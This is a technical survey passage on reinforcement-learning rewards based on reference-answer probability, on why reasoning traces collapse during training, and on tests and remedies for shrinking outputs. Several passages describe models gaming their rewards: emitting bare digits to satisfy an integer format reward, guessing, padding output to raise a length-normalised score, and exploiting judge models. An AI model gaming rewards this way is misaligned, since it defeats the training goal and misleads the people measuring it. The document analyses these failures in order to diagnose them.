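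Yu and colleagues object that the product is too sensitive to individual tokens. From trace A to trace B, the first token's probability rises by 0.04, which increases the product fivefold but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. Sound reasoning can therefore receive a very low reward if the reference answer uses an unexpected synonym. Longer answers are more likely to contain an unexpected token. VeriFree avoids the problem by training only on answers of about seven tokens or fewer, which Yu and colleagues regard as a serious limit on the data.

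In Yu and colleagues' ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the mean with the product cut accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. The untrained model scored higher, at 41.4% and 37.6%. (The paper's formula for the alternative is a geometric mean, but its text calls it sequence likelihood and describes tenfold swings that occur only with the plain product.) When they ran VeriFree's own code on the same base model, it scored 47.6% and 49.0%. The product therefore seems to have failed because the answers were longer and more varied, although VeriFree also differs in other ways.

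RLPR also corrects for reference answers that score highly even without reasoning. It subtracts the score the reference answer gets when it directly follows the prompt, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Under GRPO, the subtraction alone would change nothing, since it removes the same amount from every trace for a prompt. Clipping has an effect because it gives zero reward to every trace that makes the answer score lower than it would with no trace. Without this correction, accuracy was 52.7% on TheoremQA and 54.1% on Minerva.

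Response length rose steadily during RLPR training. Yu and colleagues checked whether the reward favoured short responses, using eight responses to each of 100 prompts. The rank correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged −0.06 and was statistically significant for only 8% of prompts. Eight responses are too few to detect a moderate correlation in any one prompt, but the average suggests that the reward did little to favour either shorter or longer responses. The reference answers in this data set were short, averaging about 12.5 tokens according to Wang and colleagues.

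### Short mathematical answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. On two of their data sets, MATH and DeepScaleR, which contain mathematics problems with short answers, they used RLOO with groups of 32 traces and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The table shows the results for Llama on MATH, with accuracy under both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, so lower is better.

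| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 327 |
| Correct answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Raw probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 314 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 320 |
| Summed log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.3 | 303 |

With greedy decoding, all the rewards performed about equally well. The log-probability rewards gave much better perplexity but lower accuracy when answers were sampled. Reducing the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to nearly zero hardly changes the probability reward, but it can lower the log-probability reward by many nats. Training on log-probability therefore teaches the model to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes draws a wrong one.

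Piao and Park (2026) also found in *GeneralThinker* that the summed log-probability was competitive on short answers. With GRPO and the same training data, it and a correctness reward both averaged 31.5% on mathematics and science benchmarks. On general benchmarks, it averaged 36.4% and the correctness reward 34.6%. Averaging the log-probability instead of summing it would have produced the same advantages.

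Under both log-probability rewards, traces got shorter early in training and then recovered, which the final lengths in the table don't show. By the end of training, Qwen's traces on MATH had grown from 222 tokens to 381 with the sum and 372 with the average. Neither the correctness reward nor raw probability produced the early dip.

### Long answers and the loss of the trace

The other two data sets have mostly long answers. NuminaProof contains about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and Alpaca about 50,000 general instructions with written responses. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used groups of four traces and no KL penalty in the main runs. The table gives average trace lengths, which include a few formatting tokens, so a length of about 5 means no reasoning.

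| Reward | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474.0 | 225.6 | 134.2 | 83.7 |
| Summed log-probability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Average log-probability | 9.0 | 9.0 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| Mean token probability | 9.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| Multi-sample JEPO | 34.1 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| Raw probability | 469.6 | 225.2 | 58.6 | 16.6 |

Llama's reasoning traces on proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9, whether or not the reward was normalised by answer length. They never recovered, unlike the traces on MATH.

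The models still learned to predict the proofs. Training with the summed log-probability lowered Llama's perplexity on them from 3.62 to 3.04, but supervised fine-tuning on the proofs, with no trace, also reached 3.04. For Qwen, both methods reached 2.77. Training with this reward had in effect turned into supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also estimated the log-probability of each proof from single traces and by averaging its probability over 32 traces. If different traces led to different predictions, the second estimate should be higher. For Llama with the summed reward, both estimates were −1.1124, so the choice of trace made practically no difference.

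When the reward was raw probability, the reasoning traces on proofs did not collapse, but only because the models learned nothing. Llama's perplexity stayed at 3.62 and Qwen's at 3.27. A long trace at the end of a run is therefore not evidence that the reward supported reasoning.

Alpaca fits this pattern less well. Raw probability rewards shortened Llama's traces there from 134 tokens to 59, and its perplexity worsened from 3.85 to 4.84. Qwen's traces fell to 17 tokens and its perplexity improved from 4.04 to 3.66, still far above the 2.44 of supervised fine-tuning. Some Alpaca answers are short, so P may have been large enough on those to drive training, with unpredictable effects on the rest. Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't discuss these two cases separately.

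### Why shorter traces earned more

To look for the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems from the untrained Llama model and compared trace length with reward. For proofs, the correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive but close to zero when they pooled all the traces, but clearly negative on average within individual problems. RLOO and GRPO compare traces only within a problem, so the within-problem correlation predicts the direction of training. This agrees with the covariance rule from the section on predicting what a reward will teach.

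On MATH, the within-problem correlation between trace length and reward was negative for log-probability but slightly positive for raw probability. The signs can differ even though both rewards rank a problem's traces in the same order, because correlation also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose short traces always give the reference answer a probability of 0.1, while half of the long traces give it 0.6 and the other half give it 0.0001 because they have committed to a wrong answer. Long traces then have a higher average probability than short ones (0.3 against 0.1) but a lower average log-probability (−4.9 against −2.3), so raw probability favours long traces and log-probability favours short ones.

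If long traces were more often confidently wrong at the start of training, this example would explain why trace length on MATH dipped only under the log-probability rewards. It might also explain the recovery, because a model loses less reward on long traces once it learns to reason more reliably or to be less certain after doubtful reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't test either explanation.

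For proofs, the initial model predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after a trace. An instruction-tuned model has rarely been trained to write a proof after a block of its own reasoning, so the mere presence of a trace may make its prediction worse.

They tried three remedies:

- **A stronger KL penalty.** This kept the traces longer, but the log-probability of the reference answers fell.
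- **A length floor.** The reward lost a fixed amount for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum, which ranged from 100 to 500 tokens in different runs. They set the amount to roughly cancel the reward the model had gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 steps. This too kept the traces longer and made the predictions worse.
- **A warm start.** They first trained the model to predict reference answers after traces from the original model, without training it on the traces themselves. Reinforcement learning then shortened the traces to between 100 and 200 tokens instead of almost nothing, but perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning.

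The first two results show that forcing the model to keep a long reasoning trace doesn't make the reasoning useful. If the trace makes the reference answer less probable, the model gets a lower reward whenever it has to write one. The warm start removed part of that harm, and the traces then partly survived, which supports the idea that they had been lowering the reward.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. They suggest that useful long traces may take more training to find, because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. But they point out that this doesn't explain why only log-probability rewards caused the dip on MATH, and that if it were right, the length floor should have helped. They also suggest that a model may reason internally while it writes a long answer, so a separate trace adds little. They propose testing this with data sets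 whose answers range from short to long, but have not done so.

### Long-answer runs that kept their reasoning

The loss of the trace may be a stage that training can get past with enough computation. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than supervised fine-tuning did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say those runs lasted about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and that JEPO overtook supervised fine-tuning only eventually. In their JEPO run, Llama's traces on proofs ended at 34 tokens, longer than the 9 tokens under the other successful rewards though still very short. But nobody has shown that the shorter runs would have recovered if they had continued, because the learning rate and batch size also differed.

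Wang and colleagues kept traces long without such long runs. They trained base models from the Llama and Mistral families on 200,000 general instructions whose reference answers averaged 416 tokens. The traces of both Llama models quickly became short and repetitive with RLPR's mean token probability, but stayed long with the geometric mean or the weighted sums, and a judge model continued to rate their quality well.

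The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. (These are recalculated from the individual scores, because the averages printed in the paper are about two points higher.)

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.3 |
| Raw probability | 45.7 |
| Summed log-probability | 46.5 |
| Mean token probability | 48.8 |
| Geometric mean | 53.0 |
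| Weighted sum (by −log p) | 54.5 |

Wang and colleagues attribute length collapse under the arithmetic mean to easy tokens, which can keep the reward high after an empty trace. They argue that a single token with a probability near zero makes the geometric mean collapse. That is true of a three-token answer, but in a 416-token answer, lowering one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 reduces the geometric mean by only about 1.5%. The same change reduces the arithmetic mean by 0.0012, or about 0.2% if it was 0.7 before. The geometric mean is more sensitive to hard tokens, but the difference is one of degree.

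The geometric mean ranks the traces for a prompt in the same order as the average log-probability, which failed to preserve traces in the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues. So dividing by answer length can't be what protected the reasoning in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. They also clipped the reward so that every trace worse than an empty one earned zero, which removes the gain from making a harmful trace shorter. They trained the model separately to mark where its reasoning begins and ends, and they used GRPO on base models instead of RLOO on instruction-tuned ones. Their run with the mean token probability had the same safeguards and still collapsed, so the safeguards aren't sufficient. It is unknown whether the geometric mean would preserve traces without them.

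Raw probability did fairly well for Wang and colleagues but failed on proofs. This may be because they standardised the rewards within each group, which can turn tiny differences in P into full-sized updates, and because some of their reference answers were short.

### When traces are too long for the reward to tell them apart

In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worry about long traces rather than short ones. They argue that as reasoning gets longer, the probability of the reference answer depends less on which trace the model wrote, so good and bad traces earn nearly the same reward. GRPO standardises the remaining differences, so it may give full-sized advantages to noise.

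The evidence comes from Qwen3-4B-Base, which answered 128 questions from MMLU-Pro and 128 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model wrote eight responses of up to 1,536 tokens to each question. Among longer traces, those that led to right and wrong answers received more similar rewards. The variance of the reward was also lower, both overall and among the eight responses to the same question.

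Difficulty could also produce this pattern. Models tend to write more on hard questions, and if the reference answer is improbable after every attempt, the rewards will be close together whatever the length. Comparing responses to the same question measures how much their rewards differ, but the trend with length comes from comparing different questions. Kao and colleagues found that the groups with similar rewards tended to come from questions on which the model was less certain before reasoning. Shortening or extending the reasoning on the same question would better separate the two explanations.

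They also give a theoretical argument. If z is a trace of n tokens, they write the log-probability of the reference answer as

log P = −W_n + ρ_n(z).

W_n is the expected entropy of the next T tokens after n tokens of output, and ρ_n(z) is the remainder, which depends on the particular trace. The argument needs two assumptions:

1. The average entropy per token eventually stops rising as the output gets longer. Then W_n is nearly the same for most pairs of lengths a few tokens apart.
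2. The difference between the remainders of two independent traces, one a fixed number of tokens longer than the other, shrinks towards zero as both get longer.

It follows that two long traces of similar length will usually give the reference answer nearly the same probability.

The first assumption is reasonable, and fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the branching factor usually falls during an output. The second assumption, that remainders converge, is close to assuming the conclusion that rewards converge. Rearranging the formula gives ρ_n(z) = log P + W_n, so the remainder is the logarithm of the reward plus a number that depends on length.

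Kao and colleagues base the second assumption on results such as the theorem in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average negative log-probability per token of sampled text approaches its average entropy. But an average over a long trace barely constrains a few tokens at the end. After a 1,000-token trace, lowering the log-probability of a five-token answer from −1 to −10 changes the average over the whole text by only 0.009 nats, but divides the reward by about 8,000. The theorem also applies to text sampled from the model, which the reference answer isn't. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question when the remainders converge. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theory.

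The RLCPR method changes RLPR in two ways. Before generating any reasoning, it estimates how uncertain the model is about each question by adding "In short, the answer is" and measuring the entropy of the next three tokens. It then drops questions at random, removing 70% of the most uncertain ones and 20% of the least uncertain.

The second change is a length penalty that applies to a group of traces only if the gap between its highest and lowest rewards is in the bottom fifth for the batch, and its shortest trace is longer than 80% of all traces in the batch. The shortest trace in the group then gets no penalty, the longest gets a penalty of 0.5, and the rest get penalties in between. The penalty starts only after 160 training steps.

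| Benchmark | RLPR | RLCPR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4% | 40.7% |
| TheoremQA | 57.1% | 61.1% |
| WebInstruct | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| MATH-500 | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| Minerva | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Average | 56.2% | 58.0% |

Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base. After 320 training steps, RLCPR had generated 0.75 billion tokens, compared with 1.99 billion for RLPR, and was already more accurate on MMLU-Pro. Some of the reduction in tokens probably comes from the skipped questions, not from shorter reasoning. Kao and colleagues suggest that the loss on GPQA-Diamond may have come from training less on uncertain questions and favouring shorter traces, both of which could limit practice on hard problems.

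Adding only the length penalty to the baseline raised accuracy by 0.6 points on MATH-500, 1.9 on Minerva and 0.6 on AIME 2024. Dropping uncertain questions without the penalty lowered accuracy on MATH-500 and Minerva, but the two changes together added 4.0, 6.7 and 1.9 points on the three benchmarks. Kao and colleagues think the penalty improves the model, which makes its uncertainty a better guide to which questions to keep.

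The penalty also did harm when it was applied too broadly or too early. Applying it to every group lowered accuracy on TheoremQA from 61.1% to 57.6%, and starting it at the first step lowered accuracy to 52.5%. With a maximum penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.5, accuracy was 55.2%. The last two results are worse than RLPR without any penalty. It is hard to see why a weaker version of a helpful penalty would do worse than none, so the results may vary considerably between runs.

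RLCPR trained on the same short-answer questions as RLPR, and reasoning traces tend to grow on such questions. Using its penalty unchanged on proofs or other long answers would be risky. Both thresholds are relative to the current batch, so the penalty could keep favouring the shortest traces even after the reasoning had nearly disappeared.

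## Finding the cause when outputs shrink during training

A fall in output length during training has several possible causes, and some have nothing to do with sequence probability. The reward may favour short outputs, the training loss may give them more weight, or the model may have stopped writing text it didn't need. A new normaliser fixes only some of these problems, so it is worth finding the cause first. Five tests, roughly in order of cost, narrow it down:

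1. Plot output length, accuracy, entropy per token, repetition and the share of outputs that hit the token limit.
2. Correlate reward with length among rollouts for the same prompt.
3. Rescore saved rollouts with each part of the reward separately, and with both summed and averaged log-probabilities.
4. Cut some good outputs short, add the end-of-sequence token and see whether the reward rises.
5. Compare the accuracy of an early and a late checkpoint on outputs of the same length.

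### Reading the plots

Accuracy should be measured on held-out questions with known answers. If length falls while accuracy holds steady, the model may have dropped needless text. If the reward rises while accuracy falls, the model is exploiting the reward. If entropy falls along with length, that suggests the reward favours certainty, as in the runs that used the models' own probability as the reward.

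Mean output length can fall because fewer outputs are truncated, so tracking the share of truncated outputs helps avoid mistaking this for length collapse. Suppose 10% of outputs ramble until they hit a 16,000-token limit and the rest average 4,000 tokens, for an overall mean of 5,200. If training stops the rambling and those outputs also come to average 4,000 tokens, the overall mean drops by 1,200. A separate plot of finished outputs would show their mean length unchanged at 4,000.

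If the reward has several parts, each needs to be plotted separately. Le, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, trained very small models on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers and easier rewards for format, one of which required only that the response contain an integer. In one run, a model with half a billion parameters cut its responses drastically and wrote little except digits. The integer reward rose sharply as length fell, and correctness declined. Someone who plotted only the total reward could have thought the model was improving.

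### The tests on an invented run

Suppose a run uses GRPO on mathematics problems, and the reward for each output is 0.02 times its summed log-probability, plus 1 if the answer is right. Output length and accuracy are both falling. The table shows eight rollouts saved from the start of the run. All the numbers are invented, and a real test would need hundreds of rollouts.

| Prompt | Tokens | Right? | Average log-probability | Summed log-probability | Reward |
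|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | yes | −0.30 | −15 | 0.70 |
| Easy | 100 | yes | −0.30 | −30 | 0.40 |
| Easy | 150 | yes | −0.28 | −42 | 0.16 |
| Easy | 200 | yes | −0.26 | −52 | −0.04 |
| Hard | 200 | no | −0.36 | −72 | −1.44 |
| Hard | 300 | no | −0.34 | −102 | −2.04 |
| Hard | 400 | no | −0.31 | −124 | −2.48 |
| Hard | 500 | yes | −0.30 | −150 | −2.00 |

The next table gives the correlation of length with the reward and with each alternative score.

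| Score | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reward | −1.00 | −0.64 |
| Correctness alone | none (all right) | +0.77 |
| Summed log-probability | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average log-probability | +0.94 | +0.98 |

The actual reward falls with length on both prompts, so GRPO will shorten the outputs. Rescoring shows that the summed log-probability is the cause, since correctness alone would favour longer outputs on the hard prompt. On that prompt, the shortest output is wrong but gets an advantage of +1.49, while the only correct output gets −0.03.

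Pooling the prompts would give the misleading impression that shorter answers are more likely to be correct. Across all eight rollouts, the correlation between length and correctness is −0.34, but it is negative only because the hard prompt has both longer outputs and more wrong ones.

If no part of the reward falls as outputs get longer, the next thing to check is the training loss. If longer outputs are correct less often, the model might be guessing successfully or dropping text that led it to wrong answers.

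Cutting an output short and rescoring it tests directly whether removing text raises the reward. Correlation can't show this, because short and long outputs may differ in other ways. For example, if the right answer to the hard prompt is cut after 250 tokens, before it reaches its conclusion, those tokens might have a summed log-probability of −85 and the end-of-sequence token −7. The sum would then rise from −150 to −92, while the average would fall from −0.30 to −0.37. The reward would rise from −2.00 to −1.84, although the output would no longer get the point for correctness. Leaving out the end-of-sequence token would overstate the benefit of cutting. With a reference-answer reward, the equivalent test is to cut the reasoning trace and rescore the reference answer after it.

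The last test compares accuracy on short and long outputs between checkpoints. For example, on hard prompts, 20% of the starting model's outputs might be under 250 tokens. If it gets 10% of those right and 40% of the longer ones, its overall accuracy is 34%. At a later checkpoint, 90% of outputs are under 250 tokens. If accuracy at each length hasn't changed, overall accuracy is now 13%, and the shift towards short outputs accounts for the whole loss. If the later checkpoint instead gets 34% of its short outputs right, it has learned to do the same work in less text. If accuracy has fallen at both lengths, training has damaged the model in some other way. Both checkpoints must answer the same prompts, or differences in difficulty will distort the comparison.

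### Causes in the training loss

The original GRPO loss divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose a group contains one right and one wrong answer of 100 tokens each, and one right and one wrong answer of 400 tokens each. The advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, but each token in the 100-token answers gets four times the weight of a token in the 400-token answers.

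| Rollout | Divided by its own length | Divided by the group's total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.0010 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.0006 | +0.0010 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.0010 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0006 | −0.0010 |

Dividing by each rollout's own length reinforces right answers more strongly when they are short and discourages wrong answers less when they are long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) makes this argument and proposes removing the division. The last column follows DAPO, a later variant of GRPO.

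Dividing by response length gives each token less weight in a longer response. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer response also has more terms in the numerator, but those terms add to the response's total weight, not to the weight per token. Their theorem that a short correct answer usually gets stronger reinforcement than a long one depends on the same division by length.

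In the balanced group above, the effects on right and wrong answers cancel, so division by length is a weak explanation for a collapse in the length of all outputs. It better explains right answers getting shorter while wrong answers get longer, so it helps to plot their lengths separately.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which GRPO developed from, uses a second network to predict the reward from the text so far, and gives each token its own advantage. The setting λ controls how far back credit for the final result reaches. At λ = 0.95, the last token gets full credit, the one before it 95%, the one before that about 90%, and so on, so the total can't exceed 20 times full credit. The average credit per token is about 0.20 of the full amount for a 100-token output and 0.05 for a 400-token output.

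Fatemi and colleagues conclude that with λ below 1, PPO favours short outputs when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative. They still recommend λ below 1, because at λ = 1 the value network's errors add up over the whole output. They also write that λ = 1 may favour short outputs whether right or wrong, but their theorem only bounds the size of the error and doesn't show its direction.

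The paper's experiments fit its main claim. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with PPO on four olympiad problems it never solved, its reward stayed at −0.5 and its responses got longer. On sets of contest problems that it solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time, its responses got shorter as accuracy rose. The same happened with GRPO, however, which doesn't use λ, so λ can't be the only cause.

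A KL penalty can also shorten outputs if the implementation sums it over tokens. If the policy gives each sampled token 0.05 nats more log-probability than the reference model does, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.04, the penalty is 0.2 for a 100-token output and 2.0 for a 1,000-token one, twice the usual reward for a right answer. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which trains small multilingual models with guidance from a larger one, divides its KL term by the number of tokens, so both outputs would get the same penalty.

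Fatemi and colleagues report a possible example of the KL penalty shortening outputs. When they ran GRPO on four problems the model never solved, every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. Outputs fell below 80 tokens, which they suggest was probably because short outputs incur a smaller penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the penalty is zero at every length until something else moves the policy. The caption of their figure also refers to the minimum response length, so typical outputs may have shrunk less. Restarting from a saved checkpoint with the KL coefficient β at zero, and checking whether the outputs still shrink, would test for this cause.

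### Deliberate length penalties

In some runs, outputs shrink because the reward includes a deliberate length penalty, which can be easy to miss. For example, *Distill Where the Student Goes* includes a small one inside its reward for answering in the right language.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare several designs. One of them, ALP, gives each output the reward

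correctness − β × length × max(share of right answers in the group, 1/G),

where G is the number of rollouts in the group and β is the strength of the length penalty, not the KL penalty. Easy prompts therefore carry a stronger penalty than hard ones.

Because GRPO rescales reward differences, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. If four correct answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and each token lowers the reward by 0.0001, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Halving the penalty would leave all four advantages unchanged.

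A length penalty can become harmful partway through a run. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness within groups. Early in training the correlation was negative, meaning shorter answers were more often correct, but it weakened as training went on. Stronger penalties also lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

The effect of a length penalty can also depend on the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models to multiply a list of inputs. After 50,000 steps of ordinary training, reinforcement learning with a length penalty produced an accurate model with short responses. Applying the same penalty to an earlier checkpoint made training fail. The paper explains that the later checkpoint could already write correct responses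 of medium length, which the penalty could then favour.

### When guessing satisfies a correctness reward

A reward for right answers can shorten outputs if the model is often right without reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models on Netflix data to give yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a user's query is sensitive. The reward depended only on the verdict.

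On that task, GRPO shortened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outputs from about 300 tokens to about 170. (The paper's text describes a collapse towards zero, but its table gives 170.) The model's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Before training, the model scored 0.748 when it answered without reasoning, so training removed nearly all the benefit of reasoning. Mistral-7B-Instruct's macro-F1 instead rose from 0.724 to 0.765.

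Dong and colleagues explain that a quick guess earns at least as much reward as long reasoning, with far fewer tokens. But a correctness reward gives no credit for using fewer tokens, so short outputs must also have been right more often at some point, or have had some other advantage. The paper does report that the model improved faster without reasoning than with it.

Unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels could explain why a policy would gain reward while its macro-F1 fell. If 90% of the correct verdicts were "no", a model that always answered "no" would earn 90% of the maximum reward but score only 0.47 on macro-F1. Comparing a model with such a constant guess is a quick check on any yes-or-no task. Dong and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's divisions by length and by the standard deviation. It raised the score only to 0.758, so neither division was the main cause of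 the lost accuracy.

Shrinkage did less harm on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter audio model for 400 steps. With plain GRPO, response length fell almost to zero, but accuracy on the MMAU benchmark rose from 65.2% to 75.2%. A reward that also scored the reasoning, combined with a mild length penalty, kept response length stable and raised accuracy to 78.0%, so the collapsed model probably missed a further gain of about three points.

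One test for this cause is to have the starting model answer without reasoning. If it is right about as often as when it reasons, the reward does little to favour keeping the reasoning.

### Telling useful shortening from collapse

Shortening is useful if the model still solves the same problems. This can be checked by grouping held-out problems by how often the starting model solves them, then comparing accuracy before and after training within each group. A model that has stopped reasoning may still do well on easy problems while failing more of the hard ones, and this drop can be missed in an overall average.

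Fatemi and colleagues' main result shows why. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on eight mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
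| Average | 57.0% | 58.4% | 6,848 | 3,119 |

The average rose only because of the science and engineering questions in MMLU-STEM. Accuracy fell by one to three points on all three mathematics benchmarks, though the drop on AIME was less than one problem out of 30. Most of the deleted text was evidently unnecessary, but some of it may have helped. Training also made the model less dependent on random sampling, raising its MATH500 accuracy from 70% to 81% when it always chose the most likely token.

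Fatemi and colleagues also point out that right answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. On MATH500, the original model's right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers 11,519. Like the −0.34 in the invented example, this comparison pools easy and hard problems, so it doesn't show that shorter reasoning on a given problem is better.

Nohara and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training the same models with penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, compared with 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

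As outputs grew longer, the most common answer among many samples kept getting more accurate, even where the accuracy of single samples levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning made the right answer the most common one more often, but it also led more samples to other answers. The same shortening can therefore help a system that samples once and hurt one that takes a majority vote, so accuracy should be measured with the sampling method the model will use.

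### Remedies and their costs

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability in the reward | The sum falls with length but the average doesn't; cutting raises the reward | Use the average, or drop the term and reward correctness | The average can reward padding; correctness needs known answers |
| Division by length in the GRPO loss | Right answers shrink while wrong ones grow | Divide by the group's total tokens | Long outputs have more influence on each update |
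| PPO with λ below 1 | Outputs shrink when rewards are positive and grow when they are negative | Raise λ | Noisier training |
| KL penalty summed over tokens | Outputs stop shrinking when β is zero | Divide the penalty by length | Long outputs can drift further in total |
| Deliberate length penalty | The reward no longer falls with length once the penalty is removed | Weaken it, delay it or limit it to easy prompts | Longer outputs |
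| Reward that guessing satisfies | Direct answers are about as accurate as reasoned ones | Use harder questions or score the reasoning | More labels or a judge model, which the policy may learn to exploit |

Changing the training method can recover accuracy lost under a length penalty without removing the penalty. *DLER* (2025) used a simple length limit, but normalised rewards over the whole batch, allowed larger updates and skipped prompts that gave no balanced signal. This recovered the accuracy that a simpler run had lost, with fewer tokens.

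A length floor or a stronger KL penalty can keep outputs from shrinking, but neither addresses the cause. In the experiments on proofs, both kept reasoning traces longer but made predictions worse. A stronger KL penalty also slows learning, and if it sums over tokens, it may shorten outputs further.

A stronger KL penalty can still be worthwhile when the reward is unreliable. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's in-house model, reports raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 in a run that also used a length penalty to curb verbosity. With the weaker KL penalty, the reward kept rising while measured quality stagnated.

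Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy. It is often the easiest remedy, but it needs a labelled test set, gives up any later gains and leaves the faulty reward in place.

A test of any remedy should start from the same checkpoint as an unchanged run, preferably with several random seeds. Le and colleagues' baseline averaged 27.5% on GSM8K over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so a single run could easily have made a useless remedy look effective.

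### Checking that the remedy doesn't reward padding

Suppose the invented run now uses 2 times the average log-probability instead of 0.02 times the sum. On the hard prompt, the right answer gets the highest reward, so the change fixes the original fault. On the easy prompt, all four answers are right, and the longest now has the largest advantage, at +1.51.

A padding test takes a good output, appends predictable text that adds nothing and rescores it. If the 50-token answer gains 100 tokens with a log-probability of −0.02 each, its sum falls from −15 to −17 and its average rises from −0.30 to −0.11. The old reward would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.66, but the new one rises from 0.40 to 0.77, so it encourages padding. Because the answers in this run can be checked, removing the log-probability term altogether would be safer.

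Training may reveal padding that nobody thought to test for. If length recovers but accuracy doesn't, and removing the extra text leaves accuracy unchanged, length normalisation has only replaced the collapse with padding. The extra text can be removed by stopping the reasoning at about the old, collapsed length and making the model answer at once.

Dong and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to restore their model's reasoning. Their first reward increased with every extra token. The second penalised outputs below a target length. The third added a bonus that grew with length, but only for correct answers shorter than the target.

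| Reward | Macro-F1, query sensitivity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below the target length | 0.760 | about 990 |
| Bonus for right answers only | 0.851 | about 980 |

The first length reward produced nonsense up to the token limit. The second produced coherent filler followed by a guess, so its length curve looked healthy while accuracy barely improved. The third produced outputs of nearly the same length as the second, with much better accuracy. The model may not have needed all 980 tokens, because a right answer still earned more for each extra token until it reached the target. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes the opposite correction, scaling each reward according to the output's length relative to other answers to the same prompt. This discourages padding, but in a run that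 has already collapsed it could favour the shortest answers again.
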